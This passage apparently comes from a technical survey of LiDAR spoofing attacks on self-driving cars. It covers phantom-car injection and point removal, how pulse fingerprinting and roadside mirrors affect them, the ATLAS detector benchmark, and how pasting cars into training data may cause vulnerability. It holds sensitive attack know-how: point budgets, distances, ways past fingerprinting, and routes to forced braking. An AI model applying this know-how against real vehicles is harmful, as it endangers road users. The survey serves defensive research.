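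The VLP-16 was the only one of the seven sensors on which the attacker could draw a chosen shape. On the VLP-32c, false points always came in pairs at the same distance because the spoofer's light reached two receivers at once. The Horizon accepted more false points than any other sensor, but random timing scattered them so widely that the room disappeared from the scan. The OS1-32 had a low count mostly because the researchers had no suitable laser for its unusual wavelength, so the result is poor evidence that random timing keeps false points out.

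The researchers then simulated the effect of random timing on detectors. They placed a complete car at 15 distances up to 14 m ahead and scattered its points as each sensor's timing would. Five detectors trained on KITTI detected the car in 80% to 100% of cases without scattering, but their average detection rates fell to between 16% and 34% with it.

The attack's average success rate against PointPillars depended heavily on the training data. It was 10% with Baidu's Apollo data, 16% with Waymo, 30% with KITTI, 90% with Lyft's dataset and 100% with nuScenes. The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes could also report a car from ten randomly chosen points. Random timing therefore works as a defence only if the detector rejects a smeared car, and some detectors don't. The test counted any overlap between the reported box and the phantom as a success, which favours the attacker. It also covered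 only 15 distances in one scene, so the rates are rough estimates.

### Limits of pulse fingerprints

A fingerprint blocks most false points but lets some through by chance. The receiver needs some tolerance when it compares the gap between pulses, so an attacker who floods it with light will sometimes produce a matching pair, which is how 113 points got into the XT32.

A hundred points are enough to exploit the weakness that Sun and colleagues discovered. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* thinned its phantom cars to a random 100 points to simulate fingerprinting that removes about 98% of the attacker's points, and the attack success rate fell by only 3% on average. The rate fell substantially only when ten points remained, and even then the effect depended on the detector and its training data.

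This makes occlusion checks useful again. An attacker who can overwrite only 2% of the beams can't fill a car's outline, so CARLO should still catch the phantom. A fingerprinting sensor and an occlusion check would therefore compensate for each other's main weakness, but no published test of CARLO or SVF uses scans from such a sensor.

A longer fingerprint would be harder to match by accident, but eye-safety rules limit how much light a sensor may emit. If the sensor divides the same energy among k pulses, each has 1/k of the strength. The echo from a large surface weakens with the square of distance, so the range shrinks by a factor of about √k. Two pulses would reduce a range of 200 m to about 140 m, and four to 100 m. Random timing does not shorten the range, which is the main reason *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* recommends it for all future sensors.

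Neither feature stops an attacker from hiding real objects. Flooding the receiver replaces genuine points with random ones, and the attacker doesn't need to control where they go. Sato and colleagues later developed a stronger version that removed at least 96% of the points in a sector 20° wide and 16° high, including on sensors with fingerprinting. This doesn't show that they could inject a false car on such a sensor, because their injection tests depend on predictable firing. They justify those tests by noting that some vehicles may still carry older sensors.

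### Attacks on moving vehicles

Before 2025, the fastest target in a published physical attack was moving at 5 km/h. Aiming is the main difficulty, since a 1° error misses by about 1.7 m at 100 m. Sato and colleagues built a system that tracks the sensor automatically, and used it to attack a vehicle driving at 60 km/h from up to 110 m away.

The removal attack succeeded in at least 96% of cases until the vehicle was 20 m away, roughly its braking distance. A car at 60 km/h takes 5.4 seconds to go from 110 m to 20 m away, enough time for about 54 scans at ten scans a second. The attack can therefore last long enough to affect software that combines detections over time. Injection at the same speed produced at least 1,000 points, about a sixth of the number injected into a stationary VLP-16 but five times the 2020 budget of 200 points.

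Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle driven by the Autoware platform, and report serious safety consequences from both injected and removed objects. In the removal test, the vehicle hit a mock parked car. That test ran at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road, according to their project page, so the crash and the 60 km/h results come from different tests. The attack assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height, so hills and bends would make it harder.

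### Authentication by time and strength

An obvious way to strengthen a fingerprint without adding more pulses is to vary something besides the gap. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, describe a chip that also varies the relative strength of the two pulses. For each measurement k, the sensor picks a gap Δt_k and a strength ratio r_k at random. It accepts an echo with gap Δt and ratio r only if

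|Δt − Δt_k| ≤ τ and |r − r_k| ≤ ε,

where τ and ε are the tolerances. Distance and dark paint weaken an echo, but they weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio stays the same unless the light overloads the receiver. If a random pair of false pulses had a one in ten chance of passing each test, and the two were independent, it would have a one in a hundred chance of passing both.

Nonaka and colleagues flooded a prototype with false pulses while it scanned a pedestrian 40 m away. All measurements failed without the new check, and 73% succeeded with it. The researchers performed the check outside the chip, by scanning the scene twice with different laser strengths and comparing the recordings afterwards, so the experiment tests the principle but not the finished sensor.

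The prototype's range was 120 m for bright targets but only 50 m for dark ones, which the researchers attribute to the optics of their set-up. They tested it only indoors and only against the original flooding attack, not the stronger one from 2025. They assume an attacker can choose each pulse's strength but didn't test one who varies it to match more ratios. The attack was meant to erase a pedestrian, so the tests didn't directly measure how many points of a phantom car would get through. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that a relay attack would need a separate defence, because such an attack returns the sensor's own pattern.

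Another approach uses the full recording of how the received light varies over time, from which most LiDARs keep only the strongest peak. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, trained a network to find the genuine echo in this recording. The network relies partly on the effect that produced pairs of points on the VLP-32c. An attacker's light reaches all the receivers active at that moment, so the same pattern appears in each, whereas real echoes differ because each beam hits a different spot.

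Although trained only on simulated data, the network recovered 92% of the vehicles that an attack had hidden in stationary tests and 73% in driving tests. Like the chip, it defends against flooding. The shared pattern should also expose a laser that injects a phantom, but that would require a separate test.

### Phantoms made from the sensor's own light

A roadside mirror defeats every fingerprint because it reflects the sensor's own pulses, which have the right gap, strength ratio and timing. Random firing times don't help either, because the attacker doesn't need to predict them.

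Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested this on a vehicle that Autoware was driving, and report that phantoms caused false emergency braking. In one of their scenarios, a mirror on a street corner reflects the beams onto the victim's own bodywork as it begins to turn. The phantom is then a copy of part of the victim, and it moves when the victim moves. If the victim travels at velocity v and n is the direction perpendicular to the mirror, the two approach each other at

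2 |v · n|.

A car that drives straight at the mirror at 30 km/h would therefore detect an object approaching at 60 km/h. The closing speed would be 42 km/h at an angle of 45°. Both speeds are ordinary for an oncoming car, so a motion check would be unlikely to reject the phantom once it had been in view for a few scans.

Bouferroum and colleagues tested MirrorGuard, their defence against these attacks, on recordings and in a driving simulator. Without MirrorGuard, Autoware stopped the vehicle for the phantom in every attack, and when another car was following, that car hit the vehicle from behind. With MirrorGuard, the vehicle did not stop and there was no crash in any drive that used the original attack.

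MirrorGuard uses fixed physical rules. Bouferroum and colleagues compared it with five trained networks, which took 3 to 11 times as long per scan. When the networks learned only from simulated scans, they removed far more real points than false ones from real recordings. MirrorGuard works only if the mirror is large enough to appear as a flat surface and bright compared with its surroundings. The phantom must also be within a limited depth behind the mirror and stay in view for several scans. The defence does not cover mirrors that hide real objects.

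### From false detection to braking

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers to work out when a sensor error changes what a vehicle does. They describe two ways a phantom car ahead can cause hard braking.

The direct route is to make the detector report a vehicle so close that the planning software must react immediately. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this difficult in practice because a convincing object is still hard to place less than 5 m from a modern sensor. The fake vehicle also has to outweigh the evidence from any camera.

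The second route uses a more distant phantom that persists and moves. The tracker tracks it as a moving vehicle, the prediction software extends its path, and the planner brakes because the predicted path crosses the victim's. The Duke team's phantoms at a junction produced a predicted collision this way from 35 m away. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this route more feasible because existing equipment can move a phantom over several scans.

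A tracker can keep the phantom even if it doesn't appear in every scan. Suppose a detector reports it 85% of the time, independently in each scan. Over the ten scans of one second, the phantom has a 20% chance of appearing in all ten and a 95% chance of appearing in at least seven, so a tracker that tolerates a few gaps would usually keep it. Real detections are not independent, because whatever hides the phantom in one scan may hide it in the next. It could therefore disappear for long enough that the tracker drops it.

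These routes come from expert judgement. Two specialists drew each one separately from the published evidence and then settled their differences. The routes are a good guide to what an attacker needs to succeed, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed. An experiment in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* supports the emphasis on persistence, although it concerned hidden cars instead of false ones. Against the XT32, which uses fingerprinting, flooding hid a car from Apollo's detector in 32% of cases. In simulations of the complete Apollo system at 40 km/h, the vehicle didn't hit the car in any of the ten drives for each distance at which the attack began. The same attack on the VLP-16 caused a collision in every drive when it began at least 18 m away. The study suggests that Apollo's tracker kept track of the car when the detector missed it only some of the time.

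An attacker can also stop a vehicle without fooling the detector. Many driving systems keep an occupancy grid, a map of which patches of ground contain something solid. Bouferroum and colleagues point out that mirror phantoms can halt a vehicle through this grid even when the detector labels them only as unknown objects. Training the detector to reject every impossible car would not prevent this, so MirrorGuard removes the false points before they reach either the detector or the grid.

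## ATLAS: recent detectors and how they are trained

Most of the detectors in the attacks described so far date from 2018 to 2020. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested nine newer ones, published since 2021, on a benchmark called ATLAS. Phantom cars fooled all nine to some degree, and the detectors that scored best on ordinary scans were generally among the easiest to fool. Zhang and colleagues blame a common training method that pastes cars from one scain into another. Their evidence is indirect, but the explanation suggests a defence that developers could apply during training.

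### How the benchmark works

ATLAS consists of twelve altered copies of 195 driving sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset, with more than 460,000 scans in total. Six copies contain phantom cars, and the other six have real points missing.

For the phantoms, Zhang and colleagues collected traces from Waymo's labelled vehicles, keeping the gaps that distance and occlusion had left in the recordings. They placed each trace 15 to 20 m ahead and up to 3 m to either side, turned it by up to 11° and set it on the ground. A simulation of the sensor's beams then decided which points would survive. If a spoofed point lay behind every real point in its beam, the simulation dropped it. If it was the nearest point, it replaced the real ones. (In 1% of these cases, the closest real point behind it survived as a second echo.)

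The point budgets are 100–200 (easy), 300–500 (medium) and 500–1,000 (hard), and laboratory equipment has exceeded all of them on older sensors. By the flat-board estimate, the rear of a real car returns about 930 points at 15 m from Waymo's sensor and about 520 at 20 m. The hard phantoms can therefore be as dense as real cars. Only the easy ones are always far too sparse, with between a tenth and two fifths of the expected points.

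Some phantoms keep a constant distance from the victim, as if the attacker were driving alongside. Others stay fixed to the road like a parked car. In both cases the attack lasts 32 scans (3.2 seconds), stops for 32 and starts again. Each 20-second sequence contains three attacks, which gives about 585 phantoms per setting. With a sample this small, a difference of one or two percentage points between detectors means little.

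A phantom fixed to the road is 15 to 20 m away only in the last scan of each attack. A victim travelling at 36 km/h covers 31 m during the attack, so the phantom starts 46 to 51 m away. At that distance, a real car's rear returns only 80 to 100 points, which even the smallest point budget can match.

### Results for the phantom cars

The table shows the ASR as a percentage for the smallest and largest budgets. The last column is for one of the point-removal attacks, which succeeds when the detector misses a real car.

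| Detector | Input | Clean mAP | Moving phantom, easy | Moving phantom, hard | Fixed phantom, easy | Fixed phantom, hard | Removal, 60° sector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CenterPoint | 1 scan | 65.7 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 32 | 77 |
| CenterFormer | 1 scan | 69.9 | 12 | 20 | 18 | 34 | 73 |
| DSVT | 1 scan | 74.0 | 12 | 28 | 18 | 37 | 71 |
| PHiM | 1 scan, in sectors | 68.7 | 7 | 23 | 14 | 33 | 74 |
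| LoGoNet | 1 scan and camera | 68.6 | 11 | 12 | 20 | 37 | 68 |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 scans | 69.1 | 12 | 29 | 18 | 45 | 59 |
| MSF-4f | 4 scans | 74.7 | 13 | 35 | 19 | 46 | 53 |
| MSF-8f | 8 scans | 74.4 | 14 | 39 | 23 | 54 | 54 |
| PTT | 32-scan history | 74.9 | 14 | 35 | 21 | 50 | 50 |

Injection succeeded in 7% to 54% of cases. In the hardest setting, with dense phantoms fixed to the road, it succeeded in 32% of cases against CenterPoint and 54% against MSF-8f.

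LoGoNet also receives camera images, which contain no phantom, but the ASR against it in that setting was still 37%. Zhang and colleagues explain that LoGoNet uses the images to enrich its LiDAR features and does not explicitly check whether the two sensors agree. A strong LiDAR pattern can therefore outweigh an image of an empty road.

Raising the confidence threshold would remove only some of the phantoms. For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the detected phantoms scored above 0.7. PHiM was an exception and scored most of the moving phantoms below 0.4.

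The attack barely lowers mean average precision (mAP), so developers who follow only this standard score would not notice the problem. MSF-8f's mAP was 74.4 on clean scans and 74.1 in the hardest setting, where the detector accepted more than half of the phantoms. A Waymo scan has about 50 labelled objects on average, so one false car adds few errors.

### Comparison with the 2020 attack

The 54% ASR and the 80% reported in 2020 come from very different tests, so the drop may not reflect progress. The 2020 phantoms were 5 to 8 m ahead in KITTI scans, and later studies often kept that arrangement. You et al., for example, assumed the same distances and at most 200 points. ATLAS changed the distance, data, budgets and detectors at once.

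ATLAS also defines success differently from the 2020 test. Its IoU threshold of 0.7 excludes some misplaced boxes that a self-driving car would probably brake for, but ATLAS sets no minimum confidence, whereas the 2020 test did.

Some ATLAS phantoms are also less convincing than those of 2020. A real vehicle may stand between the sensor and the phantom, hiding part of it. The points may also face the wrong way. Sun and colleagues rotated each car around the sensor, so the recorded side still faced the sensor, but Zhang and colleagues moved their traces into a shared vehicle frame. If that frame gives every car the same heading, a car recorded from the front would have its points on the far side, where no beam could reach them.

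Running PointPillars on ATLAS would show how much newer detectors have improved, but Zhang and colleagues did not include it.

### Accuracy and the two kinds of attack

The removal half of ATLAS imitates the attack of Sato and colleagues, which erases points in a sector around a real car. In a 20° sector, the attack erases every point, and every detector missed the car in at least 94% of cases. In a 60° sector, it erases 90% of the points, which would leave a car 15 m away with about 93, roughly as many as it returns from 47 m. The success rate there fell to between 50% and 77%. The attack generally succeeded less often against the more accurate detectors.

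Injection produced the opposite order. Zhang and colleagues ranked the detectors by resistance to each kind of attack and plotted one ranking against the other. The relation was negative, and a straight line accounted for 87% of the variation (R² = 0.87). This figure does not measure how strongly either ranking depends on clean accuracy.

ASR is less closely related to clean accuracy than to whether a detector combines several scans. In the hardest injection setting, clean mAP accounts for 54% of the variation in ASR and combining scans accounts for 86%, as calculated from the table. DSVT is nearly five points more accurate than CenterPoint-4f, but its ASR was lower, at 37% compared with 45%. Among the four detectors that use a single LiDAR scan and no camera, ASR rises with accuracy, but only from 32% to 37%.

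The nine detectors also do not provide fully independent evidence. MSF and PTT both start from boxes that CenterPoint-4f proposes, so all four multi-scan detectors share a first stage.

The success criterion could produce some of the asymmetry. Suppose two detectors both report a phantom, but the less accurate one places its box 40 cm too far to the side. ATLAS counts the attack as a success against the accurate detector and a failure against the other. If both detectors find a real car that has lost most of its points, the inaccurate box counts as a missed car. A detector that draws better boxes would therefore seem weaker against injection and stronger against removal, even if it were no more likely to report a phantom. Repeating the analysis with a lower IoU threshold would show how much of the asymmetry comes from box accuracy.

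A separate experiment also provides evidence against a simple link between attack success and clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a second copy of PHiM on a twentieth of the Waymo training data and tested this copy on a fifth of the ATLAS data. Its clean mAP was 49.0, compared with 68.7 for the fully trained version, but the average ASR over the six injection settings was about 20% for both. Removal succeeded slightly less often against the more accurate version, on average 88% of the time rather than 94%. In 2020, by contrast, ASR had risen with AP as training progressed.

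Accuracy and vulnerability could still share a cause. A detector that recognises a car from very few points will do well on distant cars and detect more cars after a removal attack, but it will also mistake a few injected points for a car more often.

### Detectors that combine several scans

Combining scans helps with real cars because each scan adds points. CenterPoint-4f merges the current scan with the previous three and corrects for the victim's own movement. If T_t describes the vehicle's position and orientation at scan t, a point p from j scans earlier moves to

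p′ = T_t⁻¹ T_{t−j} p.

The detector also receives the age of each point, 0.1j seconds.

A phantom fixed to the road lands in the same place in every scan, so 150 spoofed points per scan become 600 after four scans. A phantom that moves with the victim at 36 km/h lands 1 m farther along in each scan, like a real car travelling at that speed. Using four scans raised CenterPoint's ASR for the hard phantoms from 32% to 45% when they were fixed and from 10% to 29% when they moved. For the easy phantoms it rose by only one or two percentage points, probably because the repeated points cover the same parts of the car and so add density without completing its shape.

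Zhang and colleagues tested how much past scans affect a detector's output by tracking the success rate over the course of an attack. In one removal setting, CenterPoint-4f missed the target in about 47% of cases when only the current scan was under attack and in about 90% when all four were. The rate fell to about 15% when the next scan was clean, even though the other three were still corrupt. PTT's rate fell from about 85% to 10% at the same point, with 31 corrupt scans still in its history. Success at injecting phantoms also declined as clean scans replaced corrupt ones.

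Zhang and colleagues conclude that these detectors rely most on the current scan and use earlier scans mainly to refine their detections. They call the increase after the first scan marginal, but the rise from 47% to 90% is nearly as large as the first jump. A clean history protects the detector at the start of an attack, but with CenterPoint-4f the attacker needs only 0.4 seconds to replace that history.

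### Pasting cars into training scans

Yan, Mao and Li (2018), in *SECOND*, introduced ground-truth sampling to make training faster and detectors more accurate. An ordinary scan contains few objects and a great deal of background, so the method adds more objects:

1. Before training, a program cuts out the points inside every labelled box and stores them in a library with their labels.
2. For each training scan, it picks objects from the library at random.
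3. It pastes each object at its original position relative to the sensor, unless the object would collide with another one.
4. It adds the pasted boxes to the scan's labels, so the network must learn to report them.

The method is so common because it improves accuracy. Hu, Duan and Ma (2022), in *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection*, trained PointPillars on KITTI with and without it. With it, AP rose from 74.85 to 78.36 for moderate cars and from 70.55 to 75.41 for hard ones, but fell slightly for easy ones.

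The pasted vehicles can be extremely sparse. A public training file for DSVT, *dsvt_voxel.yaml*, allows pasted vehicles with as few as five points and sets a target of 15 vehicles per scene. It turns pasting off for the last of the 24 training passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they used these settings.

*Real3D-Aug* (2022) points out that the original method ignores visibility and occlusion. Suppose a van hid two thirds of a car 16 m away, so the library stores only the car's visible strip of about 160 points. The program then pastes that strip into a scan of an open road without the van, and the road behind the car remains visible. The label still marks a whole car, so the network must learn to detect one from the strip.

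Pasting a half-hidden car into a training scene without its occluder is almost the attack that Sun and colleagues designed with occluded cars. It teaches the network that such a car needs no occluder, whereas ordinary recordings only fail to teach it that one is needed.

The resemblance is weaker for distant cars. The program pastes each object at its original position, so a car recorded at 40 m stays at 40 m and has the right number of points for that distance. Ground-truth sampling in this form cannot explain why detectors accept the same points at 8 m.

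Variants that move objects nearer or farther could also cause that problem. *Text3DAug* (2024) points out that a moved object keeps the point density of its old distance. Hu, Duan and Ma warn that sparse objects placed nearby could lead a network to learn that density is independent of distance. They were studying accuracy on ordinary scans, but they describe the same failure that the moved-car experiments found in 2020.

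### Evidence about the cause

Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the injection results. One was that a detector's memory carries an early mistake into later scans, and the other was ground-truth sampling. To distinguish between them, they built a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT) and added it to PHiM, which processes each scan in sectors.

LOT works before PHiM looks for objects. It first estimates which cells around the sensor are occupied. From the sectors it has already processed, it predicts the occupancy of the next one, then averages this prediction with the current observation:

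X_final = 0.5 X_current + 0.5 X_forecast

Finally, it discards cells with low confidence. In this experiment, LOT's memory covers sectors of a single scan, so a phantom in one scan cannot affect the next.

LOT reduced the ASR in all six removal settings, by 2.0 percentage points on average. Injection gave a different result:

| Phantom | PHiM | PHiM with LOT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving, easy | 6.4 | 9.9 |
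| Moving, medium | 18.9 | 20.9 |
| Moving, hard | 28.2 | 27.5 |
| Fixed, easy | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Fixed, medium | 24.4 | 30.2 |
| Fixed, hard | 31.7 | 32.3 |

Injection ASR rose in five settings and fell slightly in one, with an average increase of 2.4 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors accumulating over time are unlikely to explain this on their own, and take the result as support for the ground-truth sampling explanation.

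The argument works only if other explanations can be ruled out, and there are several. LOT raised PHiM's clean mAP from 49.0 to 54.3, so its boxes may have become accurate enough for more phantoms to pass the IoU test. LOT also learns occupancy from the boxes of labelled objects, which could make it strengthen any pattern that looks like a vehicle. The increase in phantoms that pass is also small and was measured on only a fifth of the benchmark. If that means a fifth of the driving sequences, each setting contains only about 117 phantoms.

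Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that they "trace this vulnerability" to ground-truth sampling, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. A direct test would be to train the same detector with and without pasted objects and then attack both versions, but they report no such test in their main results or appendices. The explanation is plausible because pasting gives the network thousands of labelled examples that violate occlusion. It is also compatible with the argument that a detector's design makes it ignore occluders.

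Turning pasting off lowers accuracy, so in a direct test the attack success rate (ASR) could fall simply because the detector finds fewer sparse cars of any kind. A fair test would compare versions that find real occluded cars equally well. It should also include phantoms 5 to 8 m ahead, where a sparse car is clearly impossible.

If every detector in ATLAS was trained with pasted objects, this sampling alone cannot explain why some are more vulnerable than others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger detectors learn more thoroughly from them, but they do not test this. PointPillars and PointRCNN already used sampling in 2018, so it does not distinguish recent detectors from older ones.

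### Pasting only what the sensor could see

Developers could keep pasting objects but correct the combined scene so that nearer objects hide those behind them. Hu and colleagues proposed two ways to do this in 2019, both of which trace the LiDAR beams through the scene. *Culling* removes any points that something else should hide, including pasted points behind a wall. *Drilling* keeps the pasted object and removes the part of the wall in front of it.

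They compared the methods on nuScenes, where they pasted mainly rare objects such as buses and trailers. The scores come from a version of PointPillars that also receives a map of free space:

| Method | Bus AP | Trailer AP | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pasting | 39.3 | 22.7 | 31.3 |
| Ordinary pasting | 51.1 | 27.5 | 33.5 |
| Culling | 41.6 | 25.7 | 32.9 |
| Drilling | 53.0 | 30.6 | 34.0 |

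Culling is more faithful to the original scene, but it deletes so many pasted vehicles that most of the gain for buses disappears. A developer who cares only about accuracy would choose drilling.

Neither culling nor drilling restores a missing occluder. If a van hid most of a car in the original scan, the library contains only a strip of that car. Culling can hide more of the strip behind objects in the new scene, and drilling can remove background points that block the line of sight to it, but neither adds an object that would explain why the rest of the car is missing.

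Hu, Duan and Ma developed a different method, which rotates each pasted object around the sensor to a direction where at least 80% of its points lie in front of the nearest obstacle. The object's distance stays the same, so its point density remains correct. With this more realistic placement, the AP for moderate cars was 78.66 with PointPillars, slightly above the 78.36 of ordinary pasting, and rose from 77.69 to 81.04 with a front-view detector.

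However, this method tends to put objects in the open. A car that was half hidden in its original scan can end up with nothing in front of it, which is what an attacker would create. *PanoNet3D* (2020) also rotates objects without changing their distance, and removes those with fewer than three visible points. That filter removes invisible cars but keeps incomplete ones that have no occluders.

A better method for this purpose would start with complete cars and remove only the points that the new scene would block, so that every gap in a pasted car has a visible cause. *LiDAR-EDIT* (2024) comes close to this. It uses a neural network to fill in the missing parts of recorded objects, places the completed object on the ground, and recalculates which points the sensor would record. The object then has the right point density and occlusion for its new distance and surroundings. *DR.CPO* (2023)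 also builds whole objects before it applies occlusion.

A simpler option is to paste only objects that were fully visible in their original scans. The program could also move these objects farther away by removing some of their points to match the greater distance, as *VirtualPainting* does. It cannot move a distant car closer in the same way, because the recording doesn't contain the extra points that a nearby car would return.

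If a pasted car appears in only one scan, a detector that combines scans may learn that cars can appear from nowhere. *D-Aug* (2024) keeps inserted objects moving continuously from scan to scan, which should prevent this.

These methods were developed to improve accuracy or provide more training data, and no one appears to have tested whether any of them makes a detector harder to spoof. The benefit may be modest, because realistic pasting removes misleading examples without adding phantoms for the network to learn to reject. A network trained only on physically possible scenes may still ignore occlusion.

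Realistic pasting could, however, make adversarial training more effective. PointPillars and PointRCNN normally train on pasted cars, so unless Sun and colleagues turned pasting off, their networks trained on half-hidden cars without occluders that were labelled real if pasted and false if phantoms. Removing that contradiction would give a network a clearer training signal for checking whether an occluder is present.
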